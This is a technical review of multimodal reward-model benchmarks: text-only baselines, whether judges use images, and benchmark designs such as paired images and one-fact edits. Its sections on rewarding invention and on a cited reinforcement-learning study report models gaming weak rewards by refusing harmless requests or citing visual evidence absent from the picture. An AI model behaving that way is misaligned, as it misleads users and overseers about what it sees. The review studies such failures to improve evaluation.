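Li, Fan and colleagues used this figure to assess scoring heads trained on generated pictures. One head was trained to prefer the picture made from a prompt to a picture from a different prompt. It scored 52.7%, slightly better than guessing but no better than the constant answer. Another scored 56.0% after training on pairs made with the same random seed, where the rejected picture came from a prompt with one fact changed.

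The right baseline depends on whether the evaluator sees the order of the pictures. A judge that sees which picture came first can exploit the label prior, so it has to beat 53.2%, unless the benchmark runs every pair in both orders. A head that scores each picture separately can't use the order, so its baseline is 50%. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.6 points. The 52.7% result is unconvincing against either baseline, while the 56.0% result is almost four standard errors above 50% but fewer than two above the label prior.

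## Does a high blind score make a benchmark useless?

No, but it undermines a good score on that benchmark as evidence that a reward model can check answers against a picture. Researchers cite scores as evidence of this ability, while developers use the benchmarks to choose a reward model for best-of-N selection or for training. It is much less clear whether a high blind score also makes a benchmark a bad guide for that choice.

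### Some preferences don't depend on the image

Zou and colleagues point out that only one criterion in a common judging prompt, accuracy, requires the image. A judge can assess the other criteria, such as helpfulness and depth, from the answers alone. People prefer clear and complete answers, so a reward model that ignored clarity would be worse.

When both answers to a reasoning question in VL-RewardBench were correct, the annotators preferred the one with more complete and logical steps. In some of Multimodal RewardBench's general preference pairs, both answers are also correct, so the image provides little basis for choosing between them. A high blind score on pairs like these isn't a fault. Brown and colleagues count a text pattern as an exploitable shortcut only if the task is meant to measure visual understanding, and they let the benchmark's designer decide whether to fix or accept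 a flagged bias.

This defence doesn't cover hallucination pairs, which are meant to test whether an answer matches the picture. For the hallucination and general pairs in VL-RewardBench, the reviewers discarded cases where both answers were correct and differed only in style. If the wording still predicts the labels in these pairs, a model can use it to choose between answers when it should have to use the image.

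A single blind score for a whole benchmark is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose half the pairs concern clarity and half concern hallucination. A blind score of 70% would be harmless if it came from 90% on the clarity pairs and 50% on the hallucination pairs, but the reverse would be a serious flaw.

### The text and the image can point to the same answer

A model that misreads a chart may also write a muddled explanation. A judge that checks the chart and a judge that only notices the muddled writing will then both pick the other answer. A blind judge can easily get such a pair right, but that doesn't mean a judge with the chart ignored it.

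*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* reports that models could reach 70% accuracy on one dataset from the hypothesis alone, but that models also given the premise used it. When edits to the premise changed the correct label, these models were right on 75% to 90% of the examples for seven of the eight kinds of label change, and on 42% for the other.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) later covered more tasks and datasets, and found that models given the full input may still rely on the shortcut, depending on the task and the data. So it would also be a mistake to assume that a judge uses the image just because it can.

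*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies judges that look for errors in the records of AI agents, tests this by moving a misleading cue while leaving the error in place, so any change in the verdict must come from the cue. A preference pair could be tested the same way, by moving the extra detail from one answer to the other without changing which answer is right.

### What the correlation with MMMU-Pro covers

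The best evidence that VL-RewardBench is useful in practice is that judges with higher accuracy on it tend to produce larger gains from best-of-8 selection on MMMU-Pro. Across six judges, Li, Wei and colleagues found a correlation of 0.946 between accuracy and gain when the judges chose among Qwen2-VL-7B's answers, and 0.914 when they chose among LLaVA-OneVision-7B's.

Each correlation is based on only six judges, so the usual approximate 95% intervals are wide, from 0.58 to 0.99 and from 0.40 to 0.99. The two results also use the same judges, so they are not independent.

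The range of models is narrow as well. All six judges were generative vision-language models, so the result provides little evidence about reward models that output a score directly. Both models that wrote the answers had about 7 billion parameters. MMMU-Pro was also one of the two sources for VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs, so the two tests are probably more alike than a benchmark and a new task would be.

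The judges' general ability could produce much of this correlation, whether or not they used the images. On Omni-RewardBench, Jin and colleagues found correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 between reward models' scores on text, image and video understanding, so models that are better at judging answers to text-only questions also tend to be better at judging answers about images.

MMMU-Pro's builders did remove questions that text-only models could answer. But a judge also has eight attempted answers to read, and it may be able to reject a bad argument without the diagram. (The merged models that Li, Lin and colleagues tested did no worse on the Standard version without the image, though they barely beat a random choice either way.)

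A developer who only wants a good selector may not care where the correlation comes from, but using the reward model for training is riskier. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for text-only reward models, reports that its scores are a good guide to best-of-N selection. For reinforcement learning, it found that a good score was necessary but not sufficient, because the result also depended on the training setup.

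### A good score can coexist with a reward for invention

Suppose a reward model adds a point for each detail it accepts and subtracts a point for each detail it flags as false. It accepts every true detail and flags 40% of the invented ones. An invented detail then earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, so training against this reward model will teach a model to invent details. Inventing details lowers the score on average only if the reward model flags more than half of them.

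Now suppose one answer in each pair of a benchmark has one extra detail, and the detail is true in 68% of pairs (the share of MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs in which people preferred the more informative answer). The table compares this reward model with one that detects 60% of invented details.

| | Catches 40% | Catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for an invented detail | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Accuracy where the extra detail is true | 100% | 100% |
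| Accuracy where it is false | 40% | 60% |
| Accuracy on the whole benchmark | 80.8% | 87.2% |

The benchmark ranks the two models correctly. But 80.8% looks like a good score, and a developer can't tell from it that this reward model rewards made-up details. The developer can see that from the accuracy on pairs with a false detail.

Experiments with cruder rewards show that models learn to exploit weak checks of this kind. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They then used a much larger Qwen3-VL model to judge which replies had exploited the reward, for example by refusing a harmless request or citing visual evidence that wasn't in the picture.

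When the reward scored only the form of the reply and favoured refusals, 42.6% of the 2-billion-parameter model's replies exploited it. Adding a keyword check against a reference answer reduced this share to 25.5%. Adding a bonus for visual evidence, also checked by keywords, raised it to 27.7%, and from 30.6% to 36.7% on ambiguous requests. The model could earn the bonus by naming plausible objects. On questions about charts, using a vision-language model to check the evidence instead reduced the problem.

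Larger models exploited the rewards less, but even at 32 billion parameters, 54.9% of replies were worse after reinforcement learning with the form-only reward than before it. These rewards were hand-written rules, so we can't infer from the study how much invention to expect from a trained reward model with a given benchmark score.

The evidence from ordinary preference data is mixed. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with standard DPO, the share of its answers with invented content rose from 57% to 65% on MMHalBench, but the share with invented objects fell from 54.7% to 49.0% on Object HalBench.

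### Two reward models with the same score

A benchmark is a useful guide only if accuracy on it tracks something that matters when people use the reward model, whatever its blind score. Li, Fan and colleagues tested this in October 2026 using their scoring heads on frozen Qwen3-VL models. This setup let them change the training pairs and keep almost everything else the same.

Each head averages the activations at one intermediate layer over the answer's tokens, then multiplies the average *h* by its weights *w* to get the score *w* · *h*. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the head has only 2,048 weights. Li, Fan and colleagues chose the layer by its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, so they treat that benchmark as part of development and not as an independent test.

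With the rest of the network fixed, the training pairs largely determine what the head learns. In an idealised version of the training, which includes a penalty on large weights, the best head satisfies

$$w^{*} = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta\, w^{*}\!\cdot d)\; d\,\big]$$

where *d* is the chosen answer's activations minus the rejected answer's, *λ* is the strength of the penalty and *β* is a scaling constant. The factor σ is close to 1 for a pair that the head gets badly wrong and close to 0 for a pair that it ranks correctly by a wide margin. The head is therefore a weighted average of the differences in its training pairs, and the pairs it finds hardest count most. Two sets of pairs can give quite different heads that still rank most of a benchmark's pairs the same way.

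To produce such heads, the researchers sorted their edited captions by how much the edit lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well a caption matches its image. They trained one head on the quarter with the smallest drops and another on the quarter with the largest, though the paper's abstract calls these halves. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The five categories are correctness, preference, knowledge, maths and coding. They exclude the bias pairs, where a preference for short answers can decide the result.

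| Test | One head | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 59.7 | 60.3 |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 63.4 | 56.8 |

The 6.4-point hallucination gap is almost three standard errors even if we treat the two scores as coming from separate sets of pairs. The reasoning gap is only 1.7 standard errors, so the reversal there is less certain.

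Li, Fan and colleagues conclude that the benchmark doesn't show which reward a head has learned. That is true of the average over five categories, but a more specific benchmark did separate the heads, since the 6.4-point gap is also a benchmark score.

It is also unclear what the heads learned differently. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and in 43% of the pairs the edit came after that point. The quarter with the smallest drops came from those pairs, so the two heads' training captions differed in where the errors were as well as in how visible they were.

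### Choosing among a model's own answers

The heads' benchmark scores were a poor guide to how well they chose among 16 answers from one model. The table shows accuracy on 500 hard questions about photographs, with answers written by two sizes of Qwen3-VL. The untrained judge picks the answer that the 2-billion-parameter model gives the highest probability.

| Selector | VL-RewardBench | Answers from the 2B model | Answers from the 8B model |
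|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 56.9 | 71.4 | 76.0 |
| Head on the 2B model | 67.9 | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| Head on the 8B model | 68.2 | 76.2 | 74.0 |
| Most common answer | – | 73.6 | 66.8 |

The 2B head beat the untrained judge by 11 points on VL-RewardBench but by only 1.6 to 2.8 points here, a lead that could be chance. The 8B head scored 7.4 points higher than the 2B head on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, but was worse at choosing among the 8B model's answers. On MathVista and MMMU, taking the most common answer beat the heads by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

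This is consistent with the correlation on MMMU-Pro. The six judges there were separate general models that probably varied a lot in ability, and a benchmark can distinguish strong models from weak ones even if it doesn't help much in choosing between similar ones.

Using the heads to select captions didn't help, because the captions they chose mentioned absent objects about as often as captions the model wrote without any selection. Yet every scorer distinguished a caption from a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time. Benchmark pairs require something close to this, but real captions by one model differ in many ways at once, and the heads couldn't identify the most accurate one.

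### Training on a model's own errors

Li, Fan and colleagues then retrained the 2B head on 3,462 pairs of the models' own answers, with one correct and one wrong answer in each pair. For questions, a program compared each answer with the answer key. For captions, it used CHAIR, which checks the objects a caption mentions against the objects people marked in the photograph.

Choosing captions with the new head reduced the share that mentioned an absent object from about 37% to 32%, a fall of 5.1 points (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1). On a set of captions left out of its training, the fall was 4.1 points. Yet the head scored only 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for the original 2B and 8B heads. (The 67.9% in the table belongs to a rebuilt 2B head, which did the selecting.)

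The head that was best at choosing captions scored lowest on VL-RewardBench. The abstract's claim that retraining lowered the score on every reward benchmark is overstated, because the new head scored 53.9% on the reasoning pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, against 53.3% for the head it replaced. In a similar experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, a head that started from the caption-edit weights and was then trained on verified pairs rose from 68.0% to 69.0% on VL-RewardBench.

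The improvement in captions may also be narrower than it sounds, because both the training labels and the final score came from CHAIR, which checks only a fixed list of objects, not colours, actions or anything else. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) warns that a caption can avoid hallucination by leaving things out, and Li, Fan and colleagues acknowledge that CHAIR doesn't measure whether the chosen captions stayed as informative.

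Training the 2B model itself gave an odder result. DPO on pairs picked by the original 8B head lowered the share of captions with absent objects from 44.6% to 39.0%. Verified pairs lowered it to 41.4%, and randomly ordered pairs to 41.2%. A fall in hallucination after preference training is therefore weak evidence that the preferences were any good.

Li, Fan and colleagues didn't test any of these heads with the images removed, so their study provides evidence about how useful benchmark accuracy is, not about whether the heads are blind. The 6.4-point gap might come from differences in how the heads use images or in which wording they prefer. Wording preferences can change the hallucination score a lot, since a text-only reward model scored 31.4% on those pairs.

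### Which claims survive a high blind score?

| Claim | If the benchmark has a high blind score |
|---|---|
| This reward model's good score shows that it uses images | Defeated |
| It reads images better than a model with a lower score | Defeated, because the lead may come from the text |
| It picks the answers that people prefer on pairs like these | Stands |
| This reward model ignores images | Doesn't follow |
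| The benchmark's labels are wrong | Doesn't follow |
| It will choose well among another model's answers | Open, and would be open with a low blind score too |
| It is safe to train against | Open, with more reason for doubt |

A reward model that scores far above every known blind evaluator is an exception to the first row, because its score is good evidence, though not proof, that it uses the images. If the best blind score is 65% and a reward model gets 90%, the text alone could explain the result only through a pattern that nobody has found.

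A small lead is harder to interpret, because the judge may have avoided many of the baseline's errors while making nearly as many new ones. Only a pair-by-pair comparison would show whether it did.

A low blind score doesn't establish that a benchmark measures visual grounding. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* demonstrates this by adding one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis of each natural language inference example. Only the two words together reveal the label, so a baseline given just one of the sentences can't exploit them, but a model given both can get every label right without understanding either sentence.

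## How can a benchmark be built so that the image decides the answer?

The surest way to make the image decide the answer is to use each pair of answers twice, with two images that reverse which answer is better. An evaluator that can't see the images then averages 50%, whatever cues it finds in the wording. None of the four main benchmarks works this way. Benchmark builders have mostly used designs that take less work but leave some text shortcuts in place.

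| Design | Limit on blind accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drop pairs that a blind model gets right | None | Removes only that model's shortcuts, and may reverse them |
| Balance length or informativeness | 50% for a rule that uses only the balanced feature | Other features, and patterns within one type of question |
| Change one fact in the chosen answer | None | The false version may sound less likely |
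| Same two answers, two images | 50% for any text-only evaluator | Needs suitable images, and can't test clarity or helpfulness |

### Dropping pairs and balancing them

Many benchmark builders run a model without the images and drop the items it gets right. This removes only the shortcuts that model used, so Brown and colleagues could still raise a blind model's score on MMStar by training it. Dropping pairs this way can also push blind accuracy below 50%, as it may have done on VL-RewardBench.

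Preference pairs pose another problem because a guess is right half the time. Suppose the wording of 1,000 pairs gives nothing away, and a blind model guesses three times on each pair. Dropping every pair it gets right at least once leaves about 125 pairs, while dropping only those it gets right all three times leaves about 875. There were no shortcuts for either filter to remove, so the number of discarded pairs is weak evidence of how well a filter worked.

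Balancing a benchmark means keeping as many pairs in which a feature favors the right answer as pairs in which it favors the wrong one. Zou and colleagues resampled MLLM-as-a-Judge this way, so that the more informative answer was right half the time. A judge that always picks the more informative answer then scores 50%.

But a feature can be balanced overall and still predict the label within each type of question. Li, Fan and colleagues give a numerical example for training data that also applies to benchmarks. Suppose half the questions ask for a count and half ask for a description, and each question comes with one short answer and one long one. The short answer is right for 80% of the counting questions, and the long answer is right for 80% of the description questions. Always picking the longer answer scores 50%, but picking the short answer for counts and the long one for descriptions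 scores 80%.

Making the two answers in every pair equally long would prevent this. Making them equally informative is harder, because an answer with one more true detail is more informative by definition.

### Changing one fact

Another design copies the chosen answer and makes one visual fact false, such as the colour of a fence. The two answers then have nearly the same length, style and structure. However, the false fact may sound wrong even to someone who hasn't seen the picture.

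Benchmarks of compositionality (whether a model understands how the words in a caption combine) had this problem early. Models had to tell a true caption from a false near-copy, and many benchmark builders made the false captions by rule. For example, swapping two nouns can turn "a man riding a horse" into "a horse riding a man", which anyone can reject without seeing the picture. In *SugarCrepe* (2023), Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues found that models with no access to the images could beat the best vision-language models on such benchmarks.

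As a repair, they first had a large language model write false captions that were fluent and made sense. They then scored both captions in each pair with two text-only models, one for plausibility and one for grammar, and kept equal numbers of pairs in which the true caption scored higher and lower by about the same amount. A rule based only on those two scores therefore gets about 50%. This is better than dropping the pairs that the text models solve, which would reverse the models' preferences instead of cancelling them. A text-only baseline could still exploit a pattern that neither scoring model picks up.

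Builders can also check whether the editing itself affects evaluators' choices. Li, Fan and colleagues compared captions with edited copies that were still true, so a scorer based only on accuracy should have no preference. A judge that picks the caption with the higher probability under its own model chose the original 91% of the time, which isn't surprising because a related model had written the originals. On a benchmark made of false edits, the same preference would look like skill. The trained scoring head on the 2-billion-parameter model chose the original 51% of the time, and the one on the 8-billion-parameter model chose it only 29% of the time. Including some true edits in a benchmark would expose such preferences.

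### Why the false answer should be about the same image

An easier way to get a false answer is to take the caption of another image, but then a rough idea of the topic is enough to reject it. Li, Fan and colleagues show what this does to a reward model in an idealised version of training. Each caption has a topic *t* and is either correct or incorrect, and the share *b*(*c*) of captions with correctness *c* is the same for every image and topic. If the rejected captions come from other images, the best possible score is, up to a constant,

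$$s(t,c) = \log\frac{p(t\mid\text{image})\,b(c)}{p(t)\,b(c)} = \log\frac{p(t\mid\text{image})}{p(t)}$$

The correctness term cancels, so an accurate and an inaccurate caption on the same topic get equal scores. Now suppose the rejected caption is an edit that keeps the topic and switches the correctness. If a share *η* of the original captions is correct, the best score puts a correct caption ahead of an incorrect one by

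$$s(t,\text{correct}) - s(t,\text{incorrect}) = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

If 90% of the originals are correct, the margin is about 2.2. Some labels can be wrong, as long as more than half of the originals are correct.

The experiments support this less clearly than they first appear to. On Multimodal RewardBench, the 2-billion-parameter model that reached 99% training accuracy against captions of other images scored 55.9%, compared with 56.3% for the untrained model and 58.2% for a model fine-tuned on same-image edits. Even with all 4,711 public pairs, the standard error is about 0.7 points, so the 0.4-point drop below the untrained model could be chance.

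The gap between the two fine-tuned models also seems to come from the bias pairs. The model trained on other images' captions got 22.4% of these right, and the one trained on same-image edits got 45.1%. If both were scored on the full public set, that difference accounts for the entire 2.4-point overall gap. Both models scored about 60% on the remaining pairs.

The evidence that same-image edits transfer is stronger. A scoring head trained only on captions with one altered word scored 70.9% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 56.9% for the untrained 2-billion-parameter judge. On the hallucination pairs, it scored 78.1% against 59.8%. There is no VL-RewardBench score for a head trained on other images' captions, so the two methods can't be compared there. (With generated pictures, where both were tested, the same-seed edits did better.)

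Planting more errors makes the pairs easier but not more instructive. When the researchers altered one, three or all of the editable phrases in each caption, accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind was 82.0%, 97.3% and 99.6%, respectively. Accuracy on the two benchmarks changed by less than a point. A builder who wants to separate good evaluators from better ones should therefore plant only one error per caption. Even then, some of the 82% may come from false details that sound unlikely enough to reject without the image.

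### The same answers with two images

Take two answers, *a* and *b*, and two images. With the first image *a* is better, and with the second *b* is better. A text-only evaluator receives identical text both times, so it picks *a* with the same probability *π* both times. Its average accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\big[\pi + (1-\pi)\big] = \frac{1}{2}$$

The result holds for every text-only evaluator, including one trained on the benchmark's own labels. Preferring the longer, more detailed or more plausible answer doesn't help, because that answer is right in only one of the two cases. The answers must appear in the same order both times, or in an order chosen at random without regard to the label. If the better answer always came first, an evaluator could score 100% by always picking the first answer.

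Goyal and colleagues used the same idea for visual questions in 2017, and Winoground uses it for captions. *mDPO* applied a version of it in training.

Accuracy on such a benchmark also has a direct meaning. Let *G* be the share of answer pairs that a judge gets right with both images, *W* the share it gets wrong with both, and *A* its overall accuracy. The judge gets exactly one image right in the remaining pairs, so

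$$A = G + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-G-W), \qquad G = 2A - 1 + W \ge 2A - 1$$

With paired images, a judge with 80% accuracy must have reversed its verdict correctly for at least 60% of the answer pairs. Accuracy therefore sets a minimum on how much the judge uses the image, which Khanbayov and Kurban point out it does not do in general. Papers could report this share, *G*, as well as accuracy, *A*. The baseline for *G* is 0% if a blind judge always prefers the same answer in a pair, and 25% if it tosses a coin each time.

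Paired-image items can't measure a preference that stays the same for both images, such as one for clarity, completeness or politeness, because it cancels out. A benchmark should therefore keep these items in a separate category, alongside ordinary preference pairs.

Using a second photograph to reverse which answer is better also works best for short answers. If an answer makes five claims about a photograph, it may be hard to find another photograph that makes the other answer better overall. The first photograph could be edited instead, but when Khanbayov and Kurban tried this with ordinary photographs, too many of the edits were invisible to people.

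Edited images can introduce a new shortcut. Suppose the second image always shows signs of editing, and the answer that fits it always contains the stranger claim. A model could learn to pick the stranger claim whenever it detects editing, without checking the claim against the image. A text-only baseline would still score 50%, because the shortcut depends on both the text and the image. Builders can avoid this by using two real photographs, or by making an irrelevant edit to the original so that both images show the same signs of editing.

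### Judges trained to depend on the image

Developers can also try to make the judge use the image, whatever the benchmark. BIRCH does this with prompts, and Li, Wen and colleagues do it by giving more weight to training pairs that can't be decided from the text alone. Two other methods do so through rewards during reinforcement learning.

Kumar and colleagues prompt their judge, MJ1, to describe the images before doing anything else. A model tends to attend less to the image as it writes more text, and an early description gives the judge something to check the answers' claims against later. Without training, this prompt raised the base model's accuracy on 500 image-editing pairs from 62.4% to 66.2%. The rise on 500 reasoning pairs, from 53.4% to 55.1%, could be due to chance.

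Training then gives the judge up to 0.2 points for the right format, 1 for the correct verdict and 1 for consistency when the answers swap places. The consistency test keeps the judge's notes but swaps their references to the two answers, and the judge redoes only its comparison and scores. Before this reward, the judge picked the first answer about twice as often as the second. Afterwards, it picked them nearly equally often.

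The consistency reward addresses position bias, but a judge that ignores the images and always picks the longer answer would earn it every time. If the longer answer were right in 70% of the training pairs, that judge would average 1.9 out of a possible 2.2 points. On paired-image items, swapping the image instead of the answers would give a reward that such a judge couldn't earn reliably.

MJ1 scores 76.4% on the reasoning pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 57.3% for its base model. The paper includes no blind control for the trained judge, so we don't know how much of this 19-point gain depends on the images. The omission is odd because the paper defines a judge as failing at visual grounding when its accuracy is above chance but its scores barely change without the images.

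Park and colleagues change the training answers instead. They start with an answer that matches the reference and have a model such as GPT-5 list the visual details the answer relies on. The model then writes two false versions. One gets a visual detail wrong but keeps the reasoning, and the other also has faulty reasoning. The judge must rank all three, with the correct answer first and the one with both errors last. It earns 1 point for the right order, and 2/3, 1/3 or 0 for orders further from it.

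Only the comparison between the correct answer and the first false version requires the image. A blind judge that always ranked the faulty reasoning last and guessed between the other two would earn 0.83 points on average, compared with 0.5 for a random order. Using the image could still raise the judge's score, but it can earn most of the reward from the text alone.

After training on about 3,000 such sets, Flex-Judge-VL-7B preferred the correct answer to a copy with only a visual error in 85.7% of cases, up from 76.6%. Its error rate on questions it could answer itself fell from 14.1% to 7.6%. These results are encouraging, but the test copies were presumably made in much the same way as the training copies, so the judge may have learned to recognize some signs of rewriting. A run without the image would show whether it had, but Park and colleagues don't seem to report one.

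Their ablation suggests that the altered answers add little to general judging. With 10,000 training samples in each case, accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge (excluding ties) rose from 62.3% to 64.1% with ordinary preference pairs and to 64.4% with the altered ones. The ranking reward brought it to 64.8%. Since text predicts many of the labels on that benchmark, it may not show whether a model has improved at using the image.

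### What a benchmark paper should report

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to report a blind control, although it is not about reward modelling. It presents 522 open-ended tasks about things that an image or video implies but doesn't show, such as whether a van would fit between two parked cars. Guo, Gu and colleagues ran the strongest model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, three times on every task with and without the media. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed.

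| Tasks | With media | Without media |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6 | 6.6 |
| Images | 55.6 | 2.4 |
| Videos | 51.1 | 11.7 |
| Time and causes | 58.2 | 9.5 |
| Physical space | 53.6 | 5.5 |
| Social understanding | 46.1 | 4.8 |
| Abstract patterns and context | 55.6 | 6.5 |

The separate rows are useful because the overall blind score hides a large difference between images and videos. A preference benchmark needs the same breakdown by category.

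Only 4 tasks passed on all three blind attempts, while 67 passed at least once. Guo and colleagues attribute most of the passes to guesses on two-way questions, such as whether a rower passed in front of a boat or behind it. The results are consistent with this explanation. A model that guessed at random on 70 such questions and failed everything else would score 6.7%, with about 61 tasks passing at least once and 9 passing every time. At least one pass had another cause. The question mentioned a muddy channel and rescue workers, which was enough to suggest a flood.

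The 6.6% is probably a little low, because the blind prompt told the model to admit when it lacked information and not to guess, although the paper says that only the media changed.

Repeated runs should be interpreted differently on a preference benchmark because each pair has only two possible answers, so a judge that guesses at random gets 12.5% of pairs right on all three attempts. Suppose two image-blind judges both score 60%. One always repeats its verdicts, so it is right all three times on 60% of pairs. The other has an independent 60% chance of being right on each attempt, so it is right all three times on only 21.6%. The first judge has stable text preferences that someone could look for in the pairs, while the second has only a slight tendency to choose the better answer.

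Confidence intervals should be paired, which requires publishing the verdict on every item in every condition. Li, Fan and colleagues couldn't compute a paired interval for their comparison with GPT-4o because the benchmark papers hadn't published item-level predictions. On the public part of Multimodal RewardBench, their 32-billion-parameter model led GPT-4o by 73.3% to 72.8%. They calculate that an unpaired comparison would need 13 times the current number of pairs to separate the two models at two standard errors. If exactly one of the models was right on 15% of pairs, a paired comparison would need only about five times the current number. Item-level verdicts would also let readers group pairs that share an image and calculate the image gain for any category.
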